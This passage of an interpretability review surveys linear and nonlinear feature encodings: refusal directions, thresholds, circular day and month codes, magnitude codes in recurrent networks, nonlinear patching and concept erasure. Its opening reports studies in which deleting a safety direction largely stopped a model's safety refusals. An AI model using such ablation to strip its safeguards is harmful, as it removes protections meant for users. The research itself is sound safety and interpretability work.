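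Deletion separated the directions better. Removing the safety direction largely stopped safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the incomplete, unanswerable and other non-safety requests. On a shared pool of prompts, however, deleting the main safety direction stopped only 2 to 14 per cent of refusals, depending on the model, which is hard to reconcile with the large drop in safety refusals. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal stopped 70 to 87 per cent.

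A calculation shows why adding might work along every direction when deletion works well only along the mixed one. Suppose each kind of refusal has a direction made up equally of a shared direction c and a part of its own, and that these separate parts are perpendicular to c and to each other. Any two of the directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, as in Gemma. Adding a vector along one of them moves the activation along c by 71 per cent of the vector's length, and a longer vector makes up the difference. Deletion can't be scaled up in this way. If the activation lies along c, deleting one of the directions removes only half of its value there. Deleting the average of all 11 removes 92 per cent, because the average has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with c.

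When Joad and colleagues broke the activations down with sparse autoencoders, they also found a small set of components that was active across many kinds of refusal. A larger set was active in only one or a few kinds.

Wang and colleagues define the *steering dimensionality* of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions that gives reliable control over it. Extra dimensions should strengthen both adding and deleting up to that number, and make little difference beyond it. A response counts as a success only if it is also coherent. The model may use more dimensions than a researcher needs for control.

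They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions, built with three standard methods, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For safety refusals, one dimension was enough in both models, and extra dimensions added little. All three methods gave effective directions in Qwen, and two did in Llama, so control again did not depend on one particular direction.

But when an instruction told the model to refuse every request, however harmless, even five dimensions did not give reliable control. In Llama, adding three dimensions worked about as well as adding five under one method, but deletion remained ineffective. In Qwen, deletion changed the refusals but also made many responses incoherent. Deleting the subspaces for safety refusal had little effect on these general refusals, which suggests that the two kinds of refusal depend on different carriers.

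Wang and colleagues tested only the subspaces that their three methods produced, so the failure does not show that general refusal needs more than five dimensions. They computed the general-refusal subspaces from the last token of finished responses, where activations may reflect the text of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. By default, they deleted the subspaces only in the middle third of the layers. The instruction to refuse stays in the prompt, so later tokens can keep attending to it, and activations at other layers or along other directions could have sustained the behaviour.

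## What can a nonlinear encoding or readout hide?

In most of the examples so far, a network stores a feature's value along one or more directions, so moving further along the direction means more of the feature. Nonlinearity can arise in the readout or in the encoding. With a nonlinear *readout*, the feature lies along a direction, but later computation responds to it unevenly, for example by ignoring it below a threshold. With a nonlinear *encoding*, no single direction carries the feature's value. In both cases, a patch along one direction can fail even though the output depends entirely on the feature.

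### Thresholds and products

Suppose an activation has the value s along direction d, and the output is y = max(0, s − 2). Starting from s = 0, adding 1 or 2 to s leaves the output at 0, and adding 3 raises it to 1. The gradient at s = 0 is zero, so the first-order formula predicts no effect for a change of any size. A researcher who tested no change larger than 2 would conclude that the feature has no effect on the output.

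Trying several doses reveals the threshold, but averaging over inputs can blur it. If the starting values of s are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average effect of a dose α is α²/4 for doses up to 2. This curve is smooth, even though the effect on each input stays at zero up to some dose and then rises in a straight line. If real inputs reach s = 5, the network regularly crosses the threshold without intervention, whereas the direction is dormant if they never exceed 2.

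Suppose the activation holds two numbers, a and b, each either −1 or 1, and the output is their product, y = ab. Moving a from −1 to 1 changes y by 2 when b is 1 and by −2 when b is −1. If both values of b are equally common, the average effect is zero, even though every output changes by 2 in one direction or the other. Setting a to zero makes the output zero on every input, so ablating a shows that the output depends on it, which the average additive effect does not show.

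A joint patch shows that the two numbers interact. From (−1, −1), where y is 1, moving either number to 1 changes y by −2. If these effects added up, moving both numbers would change y by −4, but moving both leaves y at 1. Joint patches can also reveal a threshold. If two features both contribute to s, then starting from s = 0, a push of 1.5 along either one alone doesn't change the output, but the two pushes together raise it to 1.

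| What the researcher reports | Threshold, starting from s = 0 | Product, moving a from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0 for pushes of 1 and 2, 1 for a push of 3 | 0 |
| Average absolute effect | The same | 2 |
| Effect on each input | Shows the threshold, given several doses | 2 when b = 1, −2 when b = −1 |
| Joint patch with a second feature | Two pushes that fail alone succeed together | The joint effect is not the sum of the separate ones |

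Pushing along a random direction also raises some outputs and lowers others, so absolute effects need the same random-direction control as average effects. A researcher can also check whether some other property of the input predicts the sign of the effect, as b does perfectly in the product example.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes steering vectors that help on average but have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some inputs. Braun tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose training pairs, each with one example of the behaviour and one without, differed in similar directions. Braun attributes the unreliability to the model representing many behaviours nonlinearly, so that one fixed vector approximates them badly. But a product readout could cause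 the same reversals even if the behaviour were encoded perfectly linearly, and the correlations don't show which explanation is right.

### A feature that no line can separate

In the product example, the activations encode a and b each linearly, but the same activations encode the feature z = ab nonlinearly. The value of z is 1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

Both classes have the average activation (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction to patch. No line separates the classes either. Suppose w·h + c were positive at both points where z is 1 and negative at both points where z is −1. Adding the values at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) cancels w and leaves 2c, so c must be positive. Adding the values at the other two points also leaves 2c, so c must be negative, which is a contradiction. A line can classify at most three of the four points correctly.

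No fixed vector (p, q) can flip the sign of the product on all four inputs when added to them. It would have to make (1 + p)(1 + q) and (−1 + p)(−1 + q) both negative, so their sum, 2 + 2pq, would be negative and pq would be below −1. It would also have to make (1 + p)(−1 + q) and (−1 + p)(1 + q) both positive, so their sum, 2pq − 2, would be positive and pq would be above 1, which is a contradiction. A fixed vector can flip the sign on at most two inputs. Adding (−2, 0), for example, flips it on the two inputs with a = 1 but not on the other two. A vector that works on every input has to depend on the input. For example, subtracting 2a from the first coordinate turns a into −a, which always flips the sign of the product.

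An interchange patch along the first coordinate gives z its value on the other input only if the two inputs have the same b. This happens for only half of all pairs, so the patch doesn't solve the problem.

Subspace erasure fails in a more misleading way. Because the class averages are already equal, a method such as LEACE removes nothing. The network behaves as before, and a refitted linear probe still has no lower average loss than a constant guess. These results would usually be taken as evidence that the network works without z, even though z is its output. Replacing the whole activation would reveal the mistake, because doing so always transfers z.

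An encoding can also be nonlinear at one layer and linear at the next. If the next layer computes ab and writes the result along a direction of its own, z has a linear encoding from that layer on.

### Days and months on a circle

Some features have values that run in a cycle. Suppose a model places the seven days at equal angles around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). A patch along the horizontal direction sees only the cosine of each day's angle:

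| Days | Value along the horizontal direction |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, with Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). If a researcher runs the model on Tuesday and patches in Saturday's first coordinate, the result is (−0.22, 0.78), which is closest to Wednesday. A direction at another angle can give all seven days different values, but a patch along it still leaves the perpendicular coordinate unchanged. Adding a fixed vector can't move every day to the next one either, because the seven moves required point in different directions and add up to zero.

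A patch that replaces both coordinates avoids this problem. The circle lies in a two-dimensional subspace, and a linear probe with two outputs can read it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) therefore call such features linear but not one-dimensional. They count a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together.

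"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" found circular representations of days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar components of sparse autoencoders. To test whether models use these circles, the paper used 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the day prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125.

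Engels and colleagues then fitted a circle to the activations at the day or month named in the prompt, within the five directions of greatest variance. They moved each activation to the circle's point for another day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, they also tried points at many angles and distances from the circle's centre, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

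Patching also worked with a circle found by a sparse autoencoder, without the task's labels. In layer 8 of Mistral, a patch in the autoencoder's plane put the new answer 2.01 logits ahead of the original one on average, compared with 2.58 for a patch on the fitted circle. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32 logits, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had no useful effect.

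These patches show that the circle is sufficient when the rest of the activation is held at its average, but not that every model with a circle calculates with it. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, but it answered only 8 of the 49 day prompts and 10 of the 144 month prompts correctly. Later work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, cited in *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), found that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle to compute.

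### What lies between the points?

If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where the activation doesn't resemble that of any day. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested what happens along such lines in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sums with days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along either the curve or the straight line between two answers.

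Along the curve, probability moved through the answers in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that are not neighbours, which the paper calls "teleportation". Near the midpoint, tokens unrelated to the task were sometimes more probable than any of the answers. Distances along the curve matched differences in the model's output better than straight-line distances did. On the task about ages, the correlation was 0.999 for distances along the curve and 0.36 for straight-line distances.

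The straight and curved paths end at the same activation, so adding the full difference between two answers' average activations can work well even when the feature is curved. The curve matters when only part of that difference is added, or when a vector computed from one pair of values is applied to another pair.

How smoothly the output changes along the curve depends on which layer is steered. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim steered Llama-3.1-8B around a similar curve for days at layer 2. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, so this real model had a threshold-like readout. When they steered at layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues had, the change was smoother. Gupta and colleagues think this is because a late activation feeds almost directly into the output, while after an early patch the remaining layers can amplify some differences and suppress others. When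 they excluded the tokens for the names of the days from the output, the steps shrank but did not disappear, so those tokens account for part of the pattern.

They also questioned whether points between two days on the circle represent anything in the model. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts, but those for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

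Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steering equally far along a separate late–early direction made it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model seems to store the time of day almost at right angles to the circle. Prompts that gave two days equal weight did not place activations in the gaps between days either. The activations moved 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre but stayed in line with one of the two days. Days are discrete, however, so a continuous feature such as colour might behave differently.

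Years are closer to a continuous feature. A model might benefit from representing them on a curve, even though time is linear. Suppose it stores a year t, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, as the point (t, t²). One linear probe can read t from the first coordinate, and another can compute 1 − t², which is highest for years in the middle of the range. If the model stored years along a straight line, the output of every linear probe would have to rise or fall steadily with the year.

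The curve also limits what a push along one direction can do. Moving the year from 0 to 0.5 along the first coordinate gives (0.5, 0), but the point for that year is (0.5, 0.25). A readout of t gives the new year, while a readout of 1 − t², which uses the second coordinate, still gives the old year's value. Whether the patch appears to work therefore depends on which readout the tested behaviour uses.

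In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) looked for such a curve in Llama-2-7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The method searches for functions of the release year that a linear probe can predict, then estimates the direction along which the model adds each function. At layer 16, linear probes could roughly separate the decades.

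Modell then steered along the curve by adding a vector for a target year to the activation at the last token of a work's title. The test covered 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, and 70 target years at each of the 32 layers. Modell measured how likely the model was to complete the release date with a year within two years of the target. The effect peaked at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on when the work came out, dropped sharply after layer 15, and was gone by layer 20. Success also varied a lot with the target year, and steering towards the 1950s made the model less likely to give a year at all.

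This is good evidence that the model uses something along the curve, but weaker evidence that the curvature matters. Modell compared the steered runs with unsteered ones, not with runs steered along a straight line. The function that linear probes predicted best was close to the year itself, so a straight direction might have produced part of the effect. The steering vectors were also scaled by 100. By the paper's definitions, a multiplier of 1 would match the curve's natural size, so the steering probably took activations well outside their usual range.

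### Features stored by magnitude

A network can store two features along the same direction, at different scales. Let x₁ and x₂ each be −1 or 1, and let the activation be the single number h = x₁ + 0.1x₂, which can be −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 or 1.1. The sign of h gives x₁. To find x₂, a readout has to subtract x₁ and then take the sign of what is left. A linear probe can't find x₂, because the values for x₂ = −1 (−1.1 and 0.9) alternate with those for x₂ = 1 (−0.9 and 1.1).

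The size of a push now determines which feature it changes. Adding 0.2 turns x₂ from −1 to 1 without affecting x₁, and adding 2 turns x₁ from −1 to 1 without affecting x₂. A researcher who tested only large pushes would find x₁ and miss x₂. An interchange patch always transfers both features, and an ablation always deletes both.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found codes of this kind in GRUs, the older recurrent design from the parity experiments. They trained the networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. The whole sequence has to pass through one activation of 48 to 1,024 numbers, depending on the size of the network. Networks of every size reached 95 to 100 per cent accuracy.

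The researchers first used a version of DAS to look for a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence, then for each pair of neighbouring tokens. Neither search worked in the smallest networks. In those networks, the gates that let new tokens into the activation closed gradually over the sequence, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before. The researchers call this an "onion" representation. The network outputs the token with the largest scale, receives it back as its next input and subtracts it from the activation, which leaves the next token as the largest.

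To test this explanation, they learned one vector for each token and a scale for each position. To replace a token, they added the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, multiplied by the scale for its position. The table shows how often the network then produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Size of activation | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Vector scaled by position |
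|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The patches for single positions often replaced several tokens at once, which is harder than replacing one. Comparing the other two methods is fairer because both changed one token at a time, and the gap between them in the smallest networks is still more than 80 percentage points. DAS found linear subspaces in small networks that Csordás and colleagues trained without feeding each output back in, so a weakness in the method is unlikely to explain its failure here.

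The scaled patch also worked in the large networks, but linear subspaces worked at least as well there. Its success alone therefore doesn't show that a network relies on magnitudes. The evidence for a magnitude code in the small networks is that the scaled patch worked and the linear patches failed.

The patch that succeeded was itself additive. It worked because its size depended on the position and its direction depended on both the old token and the new one. A single fixed vector could not have replaced tokens this way.

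### What does a failed additive patch mean?

When a push along d has no effect, at least one of several assumptions is wrong, but the result does not show which. The feature may not lie along d at that site. The push may have been too small to cross a threshold, or its effects on different inputs may have cancelled out. Later components may have compensated, or they may read the feature from another site.

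When pushing along a direction has no effect, patching the whole activation at the same site can help show why. If the whole-activation patch changes the output but pushing along many well-chosen directions does not, the site carries the feature in a form that fixed pushes miss. If the whole-activation patch doesn't change the output either, the cause is more likely to be the choice of site, or compensation by other parts of the model, than the form of the encoding.

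*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) describes a case where the encoding at first seems to be the problem. Billa gave Gemma-2-2B prompts about arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word forms and analogies. One measure, the *logit lens*, applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer and checks whether the right answer ranks first. The other adds a small nonlinear network before that step and trains it to find the answer.

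For arithmetic, geography and sequences, the nonlinear probe found most answers by about the middle of the 26 layers, while the logit lens found none up to layer 15. (The paper says the probe exceeded 70 per cent at layer 15 for all five topics, but its tables show peaks of 65 per cent for word forms and 63 per cent for analogies.) Adding a difference of means at layer 13 raised the target answer's probability by at most 0.006 on any topic, whereas adding one at layer 23 or 24 raised it by 0.16 to 0.39 on four of the five.

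Billa concludes that the middle layers encode these answers nonlinearly. The logit lens cannot show this, because it tests only whether an activation already points towards the right output token, and a feature can be encoded linearly along some other direction. Billa also reports that logistic regression classified the activations with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, which suggests that a linear code was present throughout and that later layers turned it towards the output. But that accuracy is hard to interpret, because if the classes were the two groups used for steering, always guessing the larger group would have been right 88 to 99 per cent of the time. The failed patches show that the differences of means at layer 13 had almost no influence on the answer, but not how the model encoded the answer there.

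In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (October 2026), Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues searched much more thoroughly for a useful direction. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on a puzzle in which it must combine some of six numbers to reach a target, and can abandon a line of calculation and go back. The model solved about 71 per cent of the puzzles. Near the end of an attempt, linear probes ranked a random correct attempt above a random incorrect one about 94 per cent of the time.

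The researchers built directions for correctness from a probe's weights, from a difference of means, and by optimising a vector to make a correct final answer more likely. They added these vectors at many places in the model and at various strengths, then ran the model on each puzzle again. The table gives some results for attention heads, each on 256 new puzzles.

| Direction | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
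|---|---|---|
| Probe weights, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |
| Difference of means | 5 | 4 |
| Optimised vector | 5 | 3 |

The pushes changed how long the solutions were and how often the model backtracked, but no method consistently improved the results. The test was too small to detect a slight benefit. With 5 answers corrected and 3 spoiled, the true gain could still be about three percentage points.

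The optimised vector makes it less likely that the researchers had estimated the direction badly, though they optimised it on solutions the model had already written and tested it on new ones. Nwadike and colleagues suggest looking for nonlinear representations of correctness, but a simpler explanation is that an activation can indicate that a solution is going well without containing the next step. The change that would rescue a failing solution depends on the numbers in the puzzle, so we shouldn't expect a fixed vector to supply it, however the model encodes correctness.

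### Many features do respond linearly

These failures have to be weighed against many successes, such as the single directions for refusal and moral values described earlier. Billa cites a 2026 study in which Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues found linear directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these directions affect the model's behaviour.

Billa's results are mostly about where linear steering works. Adding a direction from "London" to "Paris" at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B left its completions unchanged, but adding one at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". Across 24 pairs of opposites or categories, such as Europe and Asia, steering worked better the more often the logit lens gave the right answer at its best layer. The correlations were 0.86 to 0.91 in five models, though some of that correlation comes from concepts that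 scored near zero on both measures. In the Pythia family, the number of concepts that passed Billa's threshold for steering rose from 5 of 23 in the smallest model to 9 of 23 in the largest.

Even the counterexamples contain linear features. In the model that represents days as a circle, the time of day responded to a push along one direction. In the recurrent networks, linear subspaces for each position appeared once the activations had enough dimensions. Language models' activations have far more dimensions but must also hold far more features, so Csordás and colleagues suspect that magnitude codes could arise in transformers too, though they tested only GRUs.

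## Can nonlinear probes and patches close the gap?

If a network encodes a feature nonlinearly, a nonlinear probe can read it and a nonlinear patch can change it, even when linear methods miss it. But a flexible enough probe or patch can also do the computation itself, and so find features that the network does not use.

If every input gives a different activation, the activation determines the input and therefore all its properties. A sufficiently flexible probe could then read any of these properties, even ones the network never computes. Patching seems safer because the network has to produce the new output from the patched activation.

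### How a nonlinear patch works

A nonlinear interchange patch has three steps:

1. Apply an invertible function φ to the activations from both inputs, giving φ(h_A) and φ(h_B).
2. Replace one or more coordinates of φ(h_B) with those of φ(h_A).
3. Apply the inverse function, φ⁻¹, and let the network continue from the result.

In DAS, φ is a rotation, and swapping one coordinate is the same as an interchange patch along one direction. A nonlinear φ can also bend and stretch the space.

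This solves the product example from the previous section, where the activation is (a, b) and the output is ab. Let φ(a, b) = (ab, b), which we can invert by dividing the first coordinate by the second, as long as b is not zero. The activation (−1, −1) has the product 1, and φ turns it into (1, −1). Replacing the first coordinate with −1 gives (−1, −1), and φ⁻¹ turns this into the activation (1, −1), whose product is −1. The patch works for every pair of inputs, not just half of them, and always gives an activation that the network produces on its own.

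We could choose this φ because we knew that the network multiplies. In a real network, researchers usually have to learn φ by gradient descent, as DAS learns its rotation.

### Any algorithm can fit any network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that patches of this kind show nothing about a network if φ can be any invertible function. They use *causal abstraction*, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if patching the network has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. They prove that, with no limit on φ, we can align any algorithm for a task with any network that meets five conditions.

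The two most important conditions are that different inputs give different activations at every layer, and that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output. The other three are that the inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are; that the network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own place; and that it already solves the task. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely keep inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding. They also found no two identical activations among 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network.

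A case with two inputs, P and Q, shows why the proof works. Let φ send P's activation to (1, 1) and Q's to (2, 2). Each coordinate alone now identifies the input, so we can use the first to look up the value of any variable in the algorithm. Patching Q's first coordinate into a run on P gives (2, 1), which neither input produces. We can therefore choose where φ⁻¹ sends it, and we pick an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm would give for P if the variable had its value from Q. The second condition guarantees that such activations exist, and there are always enough unused ones to keep φ invertible. We then do the same for (1, 2), and for every other combination if there are more inputs.

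The function φ has become a lookup table for the algorithm's answers. The network contributes only distinct activations and the ability to produce each output.

Philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, early accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping between their states preserves the computation's steps. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that the criteria had to be stricter.

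### What learned maps do in practice

The theorem shows that a suitable φ exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks to serve as φ. They measured *interchange accuracy*, the share of patches after which the patched model gives the algorithm's answer.

In Sutter and colleagues' first task, a small network receives four vectors and has to decide whether "are the first two equal?" has the same answer as "are the last two equal?". Geiger and colleagues had used DAS to align a trained network perfectly with an algorithm that computes the two equalities first. Sutter and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear maps dropped substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer keeps the two equalities separate there. With nonlinear maps, the drop disappeared. The most flexible maps also reached over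 80 per cent accuracy in networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50 per cent.

Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", where A, B and C each state that two vectors are equal. One algorithm first computes "A and B" and "B and C". The other first computes "B" and "A or C". Both always give the same answer, but they respond differently to patches. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to hold the second algorithm's there. The table gives the interchange accuracy at that layer.

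| Variables in the network | Linear map, right algorithm | Linear map, wrong algorithm | Nonlinear map, wrong algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B", "B and C" | about 100% | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| B, "A or C" | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

Only the algorithm the network had learned fitted under linear maps, but both algorithms fitted under nonlinear maps. The setup favours linear maps, because training placed each variable in a fixed set of neurons. But the result shows that a nonlinear map can score almost perfectly with an algorithm the network did not learn.

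The learned maps could not fit every algorithm. In the equality task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm whose only variable is a copy of the whole first vector. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, and never exceeded 55 per cent even on the 1.28 million training patches. With only 1,000 training patches, it exceeded 99 per cent on those patches. The map was probably too small to store a lookup table for the larger set, so the claim about "any algorithm" applies to maps of unlimited capacity, not to every map that researchers can train.

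Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's variable is whether the giver is the first or second name. Only the two larger models learn this task, but nonlinear maps at the middle layer aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size. The score is based only on patched runs, so a model that cannot do the task can still reach 100 per cent.

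As training progressed, simpler maps became accurate. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close to perfect only at the end. The linear maps' accuracy roughly followed the model's own, which began to rise around step 3,000.

Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the trained model represents the order of the names linearly, but they write that they cannot justify it formally. The linear map was also sometimes more accurate than the model, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

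### Why do the maps work on new sentences?

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since it stores an answer for every combination of inputs and would be useless for sentences it hasn't stored. Yet the learned maps also worked on sentences they had not seen in training, and Sutter and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

An additional experiment by Sutter and colleagues suggests an answer. The new sentences had reused names from training, so they repeated the test on the 410-million-parameter model with different names for training and testing. They could no longer find an alignment for the untrained model. For the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well.

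The untrained model's map had therefore probably learned a rule for familiar names. An untrained network's activations contain information about which name appeared where. A flexible map can learn to compare the names and select the right output, and this rule will work in any sentence that uses those names. Success on new sentences is good evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't show that the network compared the names.

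The trained model's success with new names is better evidence, but training may give all names similar representations. A rule learned from some names could then carry over to others even if the network did not use the names' order at that site. Repeating the test on the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which can't do the task, would help distinguish these two explanations.

### Linear maps can be too flexible as well

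If unrestricted maps can fit anything, requiring linear ones may not be enough to solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations can connect unrelated features.

Swapping one coordinate under a general linear map changes the activation to

h_B + (r·h_A − r·h_B)c

where r·c = 1. The patch reads the difference between the inputs along r and writes it along c. In DAS, r and c are the same unit vector. In general, they can point in very different directions, and c can be long enough to amplify a small difference.

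Suppose an activation is (g, n), where g is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and n is −4 for singular subjects and 4 for plural ones. The network chooses between "is" and "are" from n alone. Let φ(g, n) = (g + n/4, g). Then φ maps the activation for "the man", (−1, −4), to (−2, −1), and the activation for "the woman", (1, −4), to (0, 1). Patching the first coordinate for "the woman" into the run on "the man" gives (0, −1), which φ⁻¹ maps to (−1, 4). The network now continues "the man" with "are", so the patch wrongly suggests that the network uses a subject's gender to choose the number of the verb.

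An interchange patch along a single direction could raise n by at most 1, to −3, so the verb would stay singular. The patched activation (−1, 4) is also the one "the men" would produce, so a check for unnatural activations would not detect the problem.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. The illusion that Makelov and colleagues described is a special case, in which one direction is disconnected and the other is dormant. Here the network may use both directions, but not together.

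The search for parasite features in real models used trained maps that rotate the activation and then apply a general linear map to only two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, these maps made a subject's gender influence whether the verb was singular or plural, even on held-out sentences.

A researcher might believe their second example. Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99 per cent of two-digit additions, and a published benchmark had suggested that a model might use a variable for whether the ones digits carry. If it does, patching "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not align this variable consistently, but the slightly richer maps could.

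Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations to points all over the learned plane and recorded the outputs to see how the patch worked. The carry and no-carry inputs differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

Deleting the plane lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random planes left it at about 99.1. This is weaker evidence because later layers may compensate, as the paper acknowledges.

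### Erasing a nonlinear feature

Nonlinear erasure has the opposite weakness and often removes too little. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extended linear erasure with *kernels*. A kernel classifier in effect expands each activation into many nonlinear functions of its coordinates, such as squares and products, and fits a linear boundary to those. In the product example, the expansion can include ab, which separates the classes perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues deleted a direction in the expanded space, then trained a small network to convert the result back into an ordinary activation.

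They tested this on gender in word embeddings. Before the erasure, classifiers predicted gender with over 99 per cent accuracy, whichever kernel they used. Afterwards, a classifier with the same kernel and settings as the erasure scored between 49 and 75 per cent on average, depending on the kernel. But a neural network with one hidden layer still scored 97 per cent, whichever kernel had been used for the erasure. Changing only the kernel's settings was also enough to recover gender. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same settings scored 59 per cent, while one with a polynomial kernel but different settings scored 98 per cent.

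This matters for tests of necessity because a transformer's MLPs can also extract features nonlinearly. If a behaviour survives kernel erasure, the model may still be using the feature in a way that the chosen kernel did not cover.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) aim to make a model's representation statistically independent of the feature, so that it carries no information about the feature. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to reduce a measure of dependence that, with suitable kernels, is zero only when two variables are independent, while rewarding them for keeping other information. They report that Obliviator protects gender from nonlinear classifiers that could still recover it after earlier methods, and that it preserves performance on the main task better than those methods at every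 level of erasure. However, Obliviator estimates the dependence from a finite sample, so a low value does not guarantee independence.

Removing all information about y can also remove information about z. In the earlier example, the activation is (y, z) and the two values agree on 90 per cent of inputs. After LEACE removes y, the sign of the second coordinate still gives z on every input. Its exact value also gives y, so a nonlinear function can still recover both. If y is 1 on half of the inputs, an activation that is fully independent of y can predict z correctly on at most 60 per cent of them. A network that used only z would then fail, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it needed y.

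An encoder can make a necessity test misleading in two further ways. It may store the remaining information in a form that the network's later layers cannot read, so the behaviour fails for that reason alone. If its training includes the labels of the main task, it may also learn to produce the answers itself, as a flexible patch can.

### Which safeguards help?

Limiting the map is the most direct remedy, but researchers haven't agreed on a limit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. If we applied this rule to both r and c in the formula above, the condition r·c = 1 would force them to be the same unit vector, and the patch would be an ordinary interchange patch. The rule would exclude the map from gender to verb number, but also every nonlinear code. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers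 had the same debate about complex probes and never settled it. A researcher can at least report accuracy for maps of several sizes, instead of only the best result.

Comparing these results with those from an untrained network shows how well a map can score without anything the network has learned. If the map scores equally well on random weights, its success is not evidence of a learned mechanism. But the difference between the two scores does not measure how much the trained network uses the feature. In the two smallest Pythia models, the nonlinear maps were less accurate after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training had made these models' activations point in more similar directions, which made the information harder to extract.

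Held-out patches are most useful when they leave out whole values, such as names, and not just sentences. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that which maps to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. But testing on held-out data will not catch every false match, since the map from gender to verb number worked on held-out sentences.

Patching the whole activation is a simple check in that case. Replacing the man's entire activation with the woman's gives (1, −4), and the verb stays singular, so the difference between the network's activations on the two inputs does not change the verb. The check is less useful for studying the carry in an addition problem, because replacing the whole activation may also transfer information about the other digits.

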